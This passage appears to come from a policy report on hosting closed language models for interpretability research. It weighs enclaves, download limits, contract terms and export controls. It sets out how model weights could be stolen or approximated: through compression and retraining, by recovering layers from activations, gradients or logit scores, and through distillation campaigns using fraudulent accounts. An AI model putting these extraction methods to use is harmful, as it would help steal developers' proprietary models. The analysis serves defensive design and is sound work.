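A fingerprint is useful only if people know which software produced it. Ideally, anyone can rebuild the software from public source code and get an identical result. In the Gemini pilot, the operating system's code was open and outsiders had validated Google's build process, but they couldn't reproduce individual builds because these include Google's private signing keys. The lowest layers of software in the chips are also closed, so users have to trust Intel or AMD. Under this scheme, a dishonest cloud company would generally need the chip maker's help to read the data. This is much safer than trusting the cloud company alone, though earlier generations of secure hardware have had serious flaws,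 as the 2024 report acknowledges.

An enclave does not protect a model from the experiment running inside it. If the approved software gives the researcher's code access to the weights and a way to send them out, encryption will hide the theft. Trask and colleagues make the same point about any program that one party can't inspect. A developer would still need a permitted list, a sandbox or a review.

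The 2024 trial ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud with AMD processors, and the Gemini pilot ran on Google's cloud with Intel processors. Each used an Nvidia H100 GPU. Both worked, which is good evidence that developers aren't tied to a single supplier of processors or cloud services, though both pilots depended on Nvidia. Both reports give a slowdown of less than 5%, but that figure comes from Nvidia, not from measurements in the pilots. Neither pilot involved the repeated interruptions of an interpretability experiment, so the slowdown for NDIF's kind of work is unknown.

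Model size is a bigger obstacle. The H100 in the Gemini pilot has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 40 billion parameters at two bytes each, with no room left for activations. Llama 3.1 405B would need at least 11 H100s, and a model with a trillion parameters would need at least 25. The connections between the GPUs would also have to be encrypted. Trask and colleagues warned in 2024 that the timing of messages between GPUs in a cluster might reveal proprietary information, and by November 2026 they still listed large clusters as future work.

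Governments are paying for some of this research. The UK government's call for information, *Secure AI infrastructure*, announces a joint programme of its science department, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre. It names protecting weights without losing performance as a particular challenge. In the United States, NIST has arranged to use OpenMined's software for evaluations that meet the security needs of both AI developers and data owners, and expects the results to inform voluntary standards. Neither announcement mentions experiments on a model's internals.

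### Combining the protections

The right combination depends on who runs the computers. A developer that hosts its own model already has the weights and mainly needs to confine researchers' code. It could start with a permitted-operation graph, block every operation that reads a weight, and offer a sandbox to teams that need more. An enclave would be worthwhile only if researchers insisted on hiding their experiments from the developer.

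A neutral host needs the same restrictions on code, plus an enclave if the developer doesn't trust the host's staff with the weights. Open-source server software helps because the developer could rebuild it and confirm that the enclave was running exactly that version. The two sides could also agree on the permitted operations once and have the enclave apply the list to every job. That would remove most of the half-hour review and let researchers go back to revising and rerunning experiments within seconds. The pieces exist separately, but nobody has announced a trial that combines them.

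For a first trial, a graph on a model small enough for one GPU looks more realistic than securing the current version of nnsight. The graph would exclude some experiments, but activation patching, steering and most probes need only arithmetic on activations. A developer could add the sandbox later, after authorized attackers had tried to get past the simpler version.

Whichever design a host chose, it would need to confine researchers' code before a limit on downloads could be effective. Bau proposed in the 2024 memo that a host could protect closed weights by restricting how much data leaves the service. Such a limit counts only the data that leaves through the host's own channel, so it offers little protection if a researcher's program can send data out another way.

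## What exported activations and gradients reveal

Once a host has confined researchers' code, data can leave only in the results that researchers download. In the 2024 memo, Bau proposed a limit on downloads, which could be low because researchers could do all their legitimate work on the host and download very little. To copy a very large model, a thief would then need the combined bandwidth of every user "for many months or years", and a vigilant provider would notice. Bau and colleagues went further in their 2025 submission, where the diagram labels the arrangement "no copying".

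Neither text gives a figure for the limit. Whether the limit would work depends on how low the host sets it and on what the thief wants, because a useful imitation can be much smaller than the original model.

### How long copying the weights would take

A trillion weights at 2 bytes each take up 2,000 gigabytes (GB). If the host limits downloads to 10 GB a day across all users, a thief would need 200 days to download the weights, even using the whole allowance and leaving none for anyone else. This fits Bau's description well.

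A thief could use a less exact copy, though. Companies often run models at 4 bits per weight, which would shrink the file to 500 GB and the theft to 50 days. A thief could compress the weights further than a company that needs its model to work immediately, because the thief can retrain a damaged copy afterwards. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per weight, then retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of its original training data. Its accuracy on the MMLU exam fell by only 1.6%.

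They describe this as 16-fold compression and think 100-fold may be possible, because larger models seem easier to compress. The evidence for 100-fold is much thinner, since it comes mainly from how closely compressed weights matched the originals, not from retraining a large model and testing it.

The table applies these ratios to a trillion-weight model. The last column assumes that the host divides its 10 GB equally among 100 users.

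| Form of the copy | Size | Using everyone's 10 GB a day | Using one user's 100 MB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bytes per weight | 2 TB | 200 days | 55 years |
| 4 bits per weight | 500 GB | 50 days | 14 years |
| Compressed 16-fold | 125 GB | 12.5 days | 3.4 years |
| Compressed 100-fold (a projection) | 20 GB | 2 days | 200 days |

At 10 GB a day, Bau's claim is therefore right for the full file but too optimistic for a compressed one. The host would have to cut the shared limit to about 0.7 GB a day for a 16-fold compressed copy to take six months.

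Longer thefts are also easier to catch. If monitoring had a 1% chance each day of spotting the thief, the chance of escaping notice would be 13% over 200 days, 61% over 50 days and 88% over 12.5 days. A thief who used up everyone's allowance would be far easier to spot than this assumes, and one who left room for honest users would take longer. Delay also makes the copy less valuable. Open-weight models trail closed ones by roughly three to ten months, so after 200 days the stolen model might not be much better than one anyone could download for free.

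Only someone who can read the weights can compress them like this. If the host stops a thief from reading them directly, the thief has to work from activations and gradients, which are much bulkier.

### What experiments have to send back

A low limit is acceptable only if researchers can work within it, and raw internals quickly exceed it. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and represents each token as 16,384 numbers. Saving one activation vector per layer for every token of a 1,000-token prompt takes

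126 × 1,000 × 16,384 × 2 bytes ≈ 4.1 GB.

Two such prompts would use up most of the 10 GB that all users share each day. A number that the host computes from the same activations, such as the difference between the model's scores for two possible answers, takes a few bytes.

The table compares four common methods on this model, two of which this report has not yet introduced. Attribution multiplies each activation by its gradient to estimate how much the activation contributed to an output. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers hope these items correspond to recognisable concepts.

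| Method | Data to download if researchers work on their own machines | Data to download if the host does the computing |
|---|---|---|
| Probing one layer with 10,000 examples | 330 MB of activations | The probe's accuracy (a few bytes), or a simple probe itself (33 KB) |
| Activation patching at every layer and token | 4.1 GB for each source prompt | One score per layer and token (0.5 MB) |
| Attribution for every layer and token | 8.2 GB of activations and gradients | One number per layer and token (0.5 MB) |
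| Training a sparse autoencoder on a billion tokens at one layer | 33 TB of activations | Test results only, or 8.6 GB for an autoencoder with 131,072 dictionary items |

Bau is right that small downloads are enough for patching, attribution and most probing. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues showed this for patching in their comparison with Petals. The case for computing on the host is even clearer for sparse autoencoders, because the activations for a single layer would take up 40 times as much space as the model's weights. The finished autoencoder is still large. A researcher could leave it on the host and send it text to analyse, but would then depend on the host to keep it.

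The memo's claim that users could do "the full range of legitimate work" with minimal downloads is too strong. Researchers often don't know which summary they want until they have looked at the raw numbers. Someone who downloads only an average may never notice that it combines two different groups of prompts. The host could offer plots and other ways to look at the data on its own servers, but exploring through remote requests is slower than having the data on a laptop.

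Other teams also need raw data to check a finding with a different method. The host could let them run their own analyses on the activations behind a published result without downloading them. That would preserve most of the scientific value, provided the host kept the data and the exact version of the model.

### Why activations contain information about weights

Much of a language model consists of linear layers, which multiply each input number by a weight and add up the results. A layer with two inputs and one output computes

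*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂.

Someone who knows the inputs and output for one example has one equation with two unknown weights. A second example whose inputs aren't a multiple of the first pair gives another equation, and the two equations together determine both weights.

The same reasoning applies to a layer with *n* inputs and *m* outputs, where *n* independent examples determine all *n* × *m* weights. Each example produces *m* output numbers, so working out the weights takes exactly as many output numbers as there are weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, the step that compresses 14,336 numbers to 4,096 has about 59 million weights. Working them out would take 14,336 sets of outputs, or about 59 million numbers.

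A thief therefore saves no bandwidth by reconstructing weights from activations instead of copying them directly. At 2 bytes per number, the outputs needed to determine a trillion weights would take up 2 TB, the same as the weights themselves. A limit on exported bytes slows reconstruction at least as much as direct copying, and probably more, because rounding errors mean that real attempts need extra examples.

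This comparison assumes that the activations leave the host before anyone analyses them. A program with free use of the host's computers could do the analysis there and export something more compact. To prevent this, the host would have to limit how much computation a program can do on stored activations, which would also restrict some legitimate work, such as training probes.

Gradients can reveal weights even more directly. If *y* = 3*x*, the gradient of *y* with respect to *x* is 3, which is the weight itself. A gradient that passes through many layers mixes their weights and is much harder to interpret, but NDIF lets researchers request gradients at any point in the model.

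### What researchers have extracted

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) studied services that explain a decision by showing which parts of the input mattered most. Many such explanations come from the gradient of the output with respect to the input. For a linear model, *f*(*x*) = *w* · *x*, that gradient is *w*, so a single explanation reveals the whole model.

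They also proved that, under some technical assumptions, a number of gradient queries proportional to *h* log *h* is enough to recover a network that behaves identically to one with *d* inputs and one hidden layer of *h* units. With ordinary queries, the number would have to be proportional to at least *d* × *h*. In their experiments, an imitation of a small classifier of handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 ordinary ones. Gradients helped less with larger networks, cutting the number of queries about 1,000-fold for the simplest classifier but only tenfold for the two deepest.

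Those ratios count queries rather than the data exported. A gradient for the simplest digit classifier contains 784 numbers, one per pixel, and the alternative was 784 queries that each returned one number, so both routes export about the same amount of data. A host that limited only the number of queries would badly underestimate how much gradients reveal, while one that limited bytes would treat the two routes alike.

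Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use model explanations and concluded that "raw gradients can act as near-parameter oracles", meaning they nearly reveal the parameters. In one of those studies, an imitation of an image classifier took 2.5 million queries to reach 81% accuracy when the queries returned gradients, and 20 million when they didn't. Oksuz and colleagues point out that 2.5 million queries is still a lot, so the study doesn't show that every service offering gradients is easy to copy. The models in these studies classify images, graphs or tables of data and are much simpler than a commercial language model.

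Gradients and other explanations can also reveal what a model trained on. A representative attack in the review correctly identified 2% to 4% of a classifier's training images while wrongly flagging only one in a thousand images outside the training set, so the attacker could be fairly confident about the images it identified. Limiting the number of exported bytes would do little to protect private or copyrighted training data, because the attack needs only a few numbers per image.

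The clearest evidence about commercial language models comes from *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024), which describes attacks on five OpenAI models, made with the company's permission. The attacks used the scores a model uses to choose the next token, which the service partly exposed. A model's last layer turns a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is the model's width, into a score for every token in a much larger vocabulary, so the lists of scores can vary in only *h* independent ways, whatever the prompts. With enough lists, an outsider can work out the width and then the last layer itself, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns.

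The attack extracted the last layer of ada for $4 and that of babbage for $12. These are older models with widths of 1,024 and 2,048. Finding the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. Carlini and colleagues estimated that extracting the last layers of these versions would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but didn't do it, to protect the weights. OpenAI confirmed the widths and asked them not to publish those of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI and Google both changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

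This was the first time anyone had extracted precise information about the weights of a deployed language model of this kind. But Carlini and colleagues recovered only one layer, and they saw no obvious way to recover more and no immediate practical use for it.

A limit on bytes would hardly have interfered. In a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B, with its vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the last layer has 2.1 billion weights. These make up only about 0.5% of the model and would fit in 4.2 GB, less than half of the daily allowance. No practical limit on bytes can hide the width either, because a single 33 KB activation vector reveals it.

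*On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) obtained much more from two small models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2, by recovering close approximations of the weights in their linear layers. The attack targets a form of encrypted computing in which the user's machine does some of the calculation and therefore receives activations. Such systems shuffle each list of activations into a random order to protect the weights, but the attack found a way to match up the shuffled lists.

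They then measured how well the copies predicted text, using perplexity (lower is better). GPT-2 scored 21.11 and the raw copy 47.92. After at most six minutes of further training, the copy scored 21.15.

Li and colleagues estimate that the attack costs under $1, but they use the price of ordinary text services, which charge by the token and don't return activations. The amount of data is more informative. They made 16 times as many queries as the largest layer required, about 33,000 for Pythia-70m and 49,000 for GPT-2, so they collected at least 16 output numbers for every weight they recovered. At that ratio, copying a trillion-weight model would take almost nine years at 10 GB a day. Someone who received the activations in their proper order would probably need fewer queries. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their copies become less accurate as models get larger.

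Their attack is strong evidence against relying on shuffling, but it doesn't contradict the argument for limiting bytes. It also shows that a closed model's weights are at risk once outsiders can freely read activations on both sides of its layers.

Carlini and colleagues explain why earlier methods for exact copying, including those that followed Milli's work, don't work on commercial language models. The models accept only tokens, so an outsider can't make tiny changes to the input, and they return numbers with limited precision. They also contain parts the methods can't handle and are far larger than any network researchers have copied. NDIF would remove the first two obstacles, because researchers can set activations to any value and download them at the precision the model uses. A developer therefore can't assume that its model would be as hard to copy through a service offering activations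 as it has been through a text service.

### Copying behaviour instead of weights

A competitor can also distil a model from its answers, without recovering any of its weights. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but most developers forbid outsiders from doing it to build a competing model.

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax obtained more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or fewer than 700 per account. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, or roughly 4 KB of text, they would total about 64 GB. At 10 GB a day, a thief could download them in less than a week, while the full weights of a trillion-parameter model would take 200 days.

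EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* describes further accusations in an advisory of 8 September 2026 from the National Security Agency and other US agencies, and adds that Anthropic separately blamed seven laboratories in China for campaigns against Claude. None of these disclosures measures how much the accused companies' models gained from distillation. Anthropic is accusing its competitors, so its account would be more convincing if outsiders could examine the underlying records.

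*Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published on 30 September 2026, describes a campaign to extract its models' reasoning text, which OpenAI withholds from users. OpenAI first saw the activity in early July. It says the operators got the hidden reasoning by manipulating their conversations with the models, not by breaking its encryption or getting into a database. The campaign is awkward for research access because outside evaluators want the same text.

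*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that, as of October 2026, early evidence suggested new methods had cut the data distillers collected from Claude by around 90% to 99%. But a company can measure only the campaigns it recognises, so the estimate presumably misses distillers who have learned to look like ordinary customers.

Independent tests are less encouraging. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences and six ways of imitating a model from its text. In the main comparison of attacks, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned from 1,000 answers by a 70-billion-parameter one. The paper tested the defences on a similar pair of Qwen models.

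No defence worked consistently. Detectors recognised an attack that generated questions from templates, but mostly couldn't distinguish ordinary traffic from attacks that used a fixed collection of questions. Three defences altered the answers to make them less useful for training. One had a modest but fairly consistent effect, while the effect of the other two depended on the attack. Hidden marks meant to carry over to the imitation often disappeared during training.

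Liu and colleagues also raised the number of queries from 100 to 10,000 for four of the attacks. Accuracy stayed about the same for one imitation, improved slightly for another and fell for the other two. It would therefore be hard to set a query limit low enough to make imitation harmless. But the test was limited, because the smaller Llama model was already capable before it saw any of the larger model's answers, and 10,000 queries is far fewer than the 16 million that Anthropic reported.

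A research service would give a distiller activations and gradients as well as text. These should help, because they show part of how the model reached an answer. In one group of experiments that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed, training an imitation on explanations as well as predictions raised its accuracy on image tasks by 1 to 9 percentage points. The size of the benefit for a language model with hundreds of billions of parameters is much less clear.

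A user could also exploit NDIF's ability to train new components on the server by training a small imitation of the proprietary model there and downloading only the result. An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight takes up 4 GB, well within a day's allowance. The host would have to count trained components as exports and restrict their size. A simple 33 KB probe is far too small to contain a useful language model, but an 8.6 GB autoencoder would need closer inspection.

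However, a research host would have a few hundred users it could identify, rather than the millions of customers a commercial service has. It would be hard to register 24,000 false researchers if a university or another organisation had to vouch for each one. Checking users' identities would probably do more to prevent distillation than limiting their downloads.

### Comparing the possible limits

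A host could restrict the amount, kind or precision of the data it releases, or the number of people who can receive it. It could also check results before releasing them. These measures protect against different risks, and some can make honest research less reliable.

| Limit | What it protects well | What it leaves exposed | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total bytes | The full set of weights | Architecture, single layers, the model's behaviour | Little, if the host can compute the results |
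| Type of result, such as scores but not raw vectors | Individual layers and some of the architecture | The model's behaviour | Favours questions that the host anticipated |
| Rounding or added noise | Exact values, if the distortion is large | Approximate copies | Can hide small effects |
| Quota for each user | Against one user taking a lot | Against several users working together | Restricts large projects |
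| Quota shared by all users | Against groups of users | Anything small enough to fit | Heavy users can crowd out others |
| Review before release | Against exports that reviewers recognise as risky | Data that looks like an ordinary result | Delay, and possible suppression of findings |

A limit on bytes is the easiest to enforce because the host doesn't have to understand the data. It also applies to methods nobody has invented yet, since no method can recover more information than leaves the host. It interferes little with research as long as researchers can calculate what they need before downloading.

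Restricting the type of result researchers can export gives more protection per byte. If they can export scores but not activation vectors, they can still patch and measure attributions, while someone trying to solve for a layer's weights has much less information. Scores aren't harmless, though, and hiding them didn't prevent Carlini and colleagues from reconstructing them when users could nudge the model towards chosen tokens. Their most efficient method without visible scores took 3.7 queries per score, about 15 times the 0.25 needed when the service showed the top five.

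They also found that the attack cost a tenth as much when users could both nudge the model and see its scores as when they could do only one. A host should therefore examine the permitted results in combination. It would also need a way to add new types of result quickly, because a fixed list of approved measurements would favour problems people already know about.

The evidence that rounding or noise can protect a model while keeping it useful is poor. Milli and colleagues found practically no difference when a service returned gradients averaged over many slightly altered inputs instead of raw ones. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed, simple distortion of the explanations changed an imitation's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. Li and colleagues still recovered the weights when they reduced the precision of the system's arithmetic from 18 bits to 14, and in some cases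 the errors got smaller. Carlini and colleagues think that enough noise in the output scores would stop their attack but could make the model less useful.

If the host adds fresh random noise to each response, both thieves and honest researchers can reduce it tenfold by averaging 100 repetitions of a request. The host could instead return the same noise whenever someone repeats a request, but then researchers couldn't detect or remove the error by repeating the experiment.

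Rounding poses a different risk because it can hide small effects. If changing an activation shifts a score by 0.02 and the host rounds scores to the nearest 0.1, the researcher will often see no change and may conclude that the activation doesn't matter. A host that distorts results should at least publish its method so that researchers can calculate their margins of error. It would be better to return a few scores at full precision and keep the raw vectors on the host.

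Quotas work best in combination. A limit of 100 MB a day for each user would let someone download the activations of about three layers of Llama 3.1 405B for one 1,000-token prompt. But people can share what they download, so the host also needs a limit shared across users. Even 100 MB a day adds up to 36.5 GB over a year, so the host could also set a total for each project and require a new application when a team reaches it.

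Shared quotas require the host to keep records across all users. Carlini and colleagues warn that this can threaten users' privacy, because the service has to record who asked what. A count of bytes per team would reveal much less than a log of every request, but would be less useful for spotting suspicious patterns.

Human review is best kept for unusual exports, such as a large autoencoder or a set of raw activations that a journal wants to publish. A reviewer can judge whether the stated purpose needs that much data, but inspecting the exported values won't help much, because activations for training a probe look the same as activations for reconstructing a layer. Reviewers also see findings before publication and might block unwelcome ones on the pretext of security, so the host would need to record its reasons for refusing an export.

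A strict version of these limits would still allow a lot of research. With the shared limit at 0.7 GB a day, each of 100 users would get 7 MB a day. That is enough for 14 complete patching or attribution maps at full precision, or for hundreds of thousands of individual scores. The activations of even one layer of Llama 3.1 405B over a 1,000-token prompt would not fit, because they take up 33 MB. Researchers who need raw activations could analyse them on the host or apply for a larger export.

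## What developers, hosts and researchers would have to agree

The developer of a closed model would have to agree to an export limit before a host could apply it, and to many other rules that NDIF's users rarely have to think about. The developer of an open-weight model sets its terms once, in a public licence. DeepSeek published R1 under the permissive MIT licence. Meta attaches more conditions to Llama 3.1, which people must accept on Hugging Face before downloading it. NDIF relies on these licences and permission checks, so it doesn't have to negotiate with either company.

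A closed model has no public licence or download page, so someone would have to write the terms from scratch, and several organisations with different interests would have to sign them.

### Who would have to sign

If a closed model ran on NDIF's present computers, five parties would have a say. The developer owns the weights, and Northeastern University runs the service. NCSA, part of the University of Illinois, owns the computers, so employees of a second university could physically access the machines holding the model. NSF funds the service, and according to NDIF, the Delta system is also part of NSF's portfolio of research computers. The researcher's home university would probably have to sign the agreement too, because a graduate student can't credibly promise to compensate a company for a stolen model.

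A shared host would at least reduce the number of contracts. Suppose four developers each wanted to admit researchers from the 63 universities and colleges in NDIF's training network. Separate agreements would require 4 × 63 = 252 contracts, while a host that signed once with each developer and each university would need 4 + 63 = 67. Developers running their own access programmes could save effort with a standard contract, but they would first have to agree on one. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes current access standards as fragmented, with each company making its own arrangements for different groups.

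### Terms that would cause disagreement

The contract would have to name the version of the model. A developer could most easily offer the version it currently sells, but researchers need one that stays the same. They may also want a copy without the product's safety training for comparison, which a developer would be especially reluctant to supply because it would be the most useful to a thief. The host can easily identify the version by publishing a hash of the weights, which lets two teams confirm that they studied the same model but reveals nothing useful about the weights' values.

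Developers would want a veto over who gets an account. A reasonable compromise would let them exclude categories of people listed in the contract in advance, such as employees of competitors, but not individual academics. The host should also publish its admission criteria. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, set up a group of outside partners in 2021 without publishing criteria for joining. The first members were largely the biggest cloud and security companies, and CISA's advisory committee urged it to clarify how others could join. Without published criteria, a research host would probably admit mostly famous laboratories.

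If an outside auditor kept the logs of researchers' work, the contract would have to state what the developer routinely learns, such as how much data each team has exported, and when the developer may see a suspicious team's log. A thief might finish before the auditor had read the log, so the host would need the power to freeze an account immediately, before any dispute was resolved.

Agreeing on publication would be harder. Universities generally resist contracts that let a company block a paper, but a developer needs some chance to remove trade secrets. The contract could give the developer 30 days to review a paper, limit objections to a written list of confidential details, and treat silence as consent. It should never treat a result as confidential just because it is embarrassing. Even with these terms, interpretability papers often depend on details the developer would put on the list.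 For example, "layer 40 of 96" reveals the model's depth. The paper could instead say that the mechanism is about 40% of the way through the model, which is enough for many readers but not for someone who wants to repeat the experiment.

Researchers will also find vulnerabilities. With ordinary software, they often give the vendor 90 days to fix the flaw before publishing. A weakness in a language model may take longer to remove because the developer has to retrain the model, and the same attack may work on other companies' models. A contract that allowed the researcher to tell only one developer would leave the others exposed. The contract should therefore let the host warn the other developers in confidence, even though they are competitors.

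A contract can perhaps achieve least on liability for a leak. Bau roughly estimates that the electricity to train a large model costs about $100 million, more than ten times NDIF's founding grant. A university that accepted full liability couldn't pay for the loss, and public universities often face legal limits on promising to cover another party's losses. It would also be hard to prove whose copy had leaked, since the developer and the host would hold the same weights. The developer could make tiny, harmless changes to the host's copy so that a stolen file could be traced, but a thief who compressed and retrained the copy might erase them.

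The likely compromise is that a careless host pays a limited sum, backed by insurance. The developer would still bear most of the loss, so it would have good reason to insist on strong technical protection or to keep the weights itself, whatever the contract terms.

### Withdrawing a model after researchers have published on it

Bau counts the ability to withdraw a model among the main advantages of a hosted service, but withdrawing a model can make a published result impossible to check.

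Suppose a developer gives a host version A of its model in January. In September, a team reports that a pattern of activations appears when the model conceals a mistake, and that suppressing the pattern makes the model admit the mistake. In November, the developer replaces version A with version B. A second team repeats the experiment on version B and does not get the same result. The first team may have been wrong, or the new training may have changed the mechanism, and nobody outside the company can tell which. Probes and adapters trained on version A also stop being useful.

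The contract could handle this in several ways:

| Withdrawal clause | Protection for the developer | What later researchers can do |
|---|---|---|
| At any time, for any reason | Complete | Read the paper and any saved data |
| After 90 days' notice | Complete after the delay | Repeat a few important experiments, if they hear in time |
| Fixed term, with early withdrawal for listed emergencies | Good in an emergency, limited otherwise | Repeat or extend any experiment until the term ends |
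| General access ends, but a sealed copy remains | Less exposure, but another copy still exists | Repeat approved experiments under supervision |

Saving the first team's activations would help under any of these clauses, but it wouldn't be enough. A second team could use the files to check the analysis for errors. It would still need the model to try different prompts or suppress different activations.

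The developer's need for an unrestricted right to withdraw a model depends on whether the danger is misuse or theft. If people are misusing a model that millions of customers can still buy access to, removing it from a research host with a few hundred identified users will make little difference. Withdrawal does more to prevent theft, because it removes a copy that could be stolen. But a stolen model loses value as open-weight models catch up, and a two-year-old general-purpose model offers a thief few abilities that aren't available for free. Its architecture might still reveal methods the developer uses in newer models, and attackers could use the old model to prepare attacks on its successors.

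Studies and their replications take years, so by the time researchers most need the old version, its theft would do the developer less harm. The best compromise therefore seems to be a fixed term of two or three years, followed by a sealed copy. Confidential computing could make this easier to accept. If the host stored only encrypted weights and the developer released the key each time an approved enclave started, the developer could end access by withholding the key. A third party would need to hold a second key so that the developer couldn't also block approved replications.

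### Export controls and foreign nationals

No private contract could guarantee access even for a fixed term, because a government can order a developer to stop providing it. On 12 June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, directed Anthropic to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national". According to RUSI, the directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic responded by cutting off every customer.

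According to the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*, the Commerce Department then let specific trusted partners and their foreign employees use both models from 26 June, and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. The institute, an advocacy group that supports the administration's approach, attributes the controls to a demonstration that users could get past the models' safeguards and to fears that Chinese or Russian military intelligence might use the models.

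The directive covered access to the models, not just possession of the weights. A host that kept the weights in the United States and returned only small results would still have had to exclude foreign nationals. Many graduate students who meet NDIF's current access rules aren't US citizens. The host would have had to check the nationality of every user and employee, or close the service to everyone, as Anthropic did.

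The exemption of 26 June would have helped only a host on the government's list of trusted partners. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that about 100 organisations had access by August, under criteria the government hadn't published. De Mooy expects researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups never to have the standing to negotiate a place on the list. That may be too pessimistic for a large university with government contracts, but it is probably right for a small academic group.

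A clause letting the developer veto papers could also affect foreign students. US export rules generally exempt the results of university research that the researchers are free to publish, and a veto could put that exemption at risk. The exemption wouldn't cover the closed model itself or confidential details about it, so a host would need legal advice on each model even without a veto.

Before the June episode, a developer could expect a paper on a new attack to bring some embarrassment and repair work. Now it also has to consider that the government might take the model off the market. This could make developers more eager to control what researchers publish, although it also gives them a reason to have friendly researchers find the flaws first.

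A government can restrict which customers get access to a model without issuing a formal export order. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer, because of security concerns. De Mooy puts the length of the restricted rollout at two weeks. A hosting contract would need to state whether the developer may suspend research in response to such a request and, if so, whether the fixed term is extended by the length of the suspension.

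### Whether the NSF award covers closed models

Even if a developer agreed to everything, NDIF might need NSF's permission. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a copy of the federal award record, describes the purpose as experiments on "the largest-scale open AI systems" and says the hardware is to host "the largest open pretrained machine learning models". Claude and Gemini don't fit either description. The text doesn't expressly forbid closed models, but a cautious university lawyer probably wouldn't treat that as permission.

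The record also includes a promise of "transparent and reproducible experiments". A closed model would serve that aim poorly if its developer could remove it without notice, so Northeastern would have a better case for one with a fixed term and a sealed copy.

The award's wording on software is broader. It describes a library that scientists can use to inspect and modify AI models, either on the shared service or on their own smaller computers. A developer can already run the open-source code on its own machines, and nothing in the award suggests that this needs NSF's approval. It is unclear whether the award allows a developer to place a secret model on computers that NSF pays for.

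The usual route would be for Northeastern to ask NSF to approve adding a closed model, since federal grant rules generally require a university to get written approval before it changes a project's scope or objectives. NSF would probably expect an early conversation because the award is a cooperative agreement, in which the agency takes a more active part than in an ordinary grant. The public record contains a summary of the award but not its full conditions. It isn't publicly known whether NSF would regard one closed model as a change of scope, whether it would agree, or whether Northeastern has raised the subject.

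The record lists Northeastern as the recipient and no planned subawards, which are portions of a grant that the recipient passes to another institution. NCSA's role therefore presumably rests on some other arrangement. A developer would want to check that arrangement separately, since NCSA's staff and rules would help determine who could access the weights.

### What the precedents allow

Developers have already signed agreements that resemble parts of this proposal. None of those in the table provides for open-ended academic research.

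| Arrangement | Who gets access | Purpose | Main difference from academic research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model on Venado | Researchers at three US national laboratories | National security science | Scientists use the model as a tool and work on a classified network |
| US and UK testing agreements | Government institutes | Tests of capabilities and safeguards | The institutes study risks of interest to government |
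| Executive Order 14409 | The US government, then trusted partners | Cybersecurity | Brief early access under secret criteria |

The best precedent for letting the weights leave the developer is the installation of an OpenAI reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos in New Mexico. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) announced in January that the company would work with Microsoft to install the model, and that researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia would share it. In August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that o3 was running on Venado.

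OpenAI took the transfer seriously enough that its representative brought the weights to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security, according to a passage from Keating's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

This is strong evidence that a leading developer will put a valuable closed model on someone else's computer, but much weaker evidence that it would choose a university's. Los Alamos is a nuclear weapons laboratory, and Venado had moved to a classified network. Few academic computing centres could offer comparable protection, or would want to. A classified network would also exclude most of the students and foreign researchers who might use NDIF.

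The purpose was also different. The laboratory's examples include using o3 to help study how plutonium ages and guard against biological threats. Neither announcement mentions reading the model's activations. For nuclear security work, OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice from its own researchers with security clearances. Reviewing use cases makes sense when a laboratory has a few planned applications, but it would suit interpretability research as poorly as reviewing every job would.

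OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks before Los Alamos announced that o3 was running on Venado. The laboratory was evidently willing to work with a model that was no longer OpenAI's newest, and interpretability researchers would probably also accept an older model if the version did not change.

Government testing agreements come closer to studying the model itself. According to the accounting firm EY, the US administration announced on 5 May 2026 that several leading developers had voluntarily agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, access to models before release. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests closed models by agreement. Both bodies have examined developers' safeguards in detail, but Charnock and colleagues found no public record of either getting full access to a closed model's activations or gradients.

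These institutes can protect classified information and give a company early warning about national security risks. They choose subjects that matter to governments, so a linguist who wants to know how Claude represents grammar would have no place in such an agreement. They also may not publish their findings. De Mooy writes that the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports of its assessments, although CAISI's assessment of the open-weight GLM-5.3 is public.

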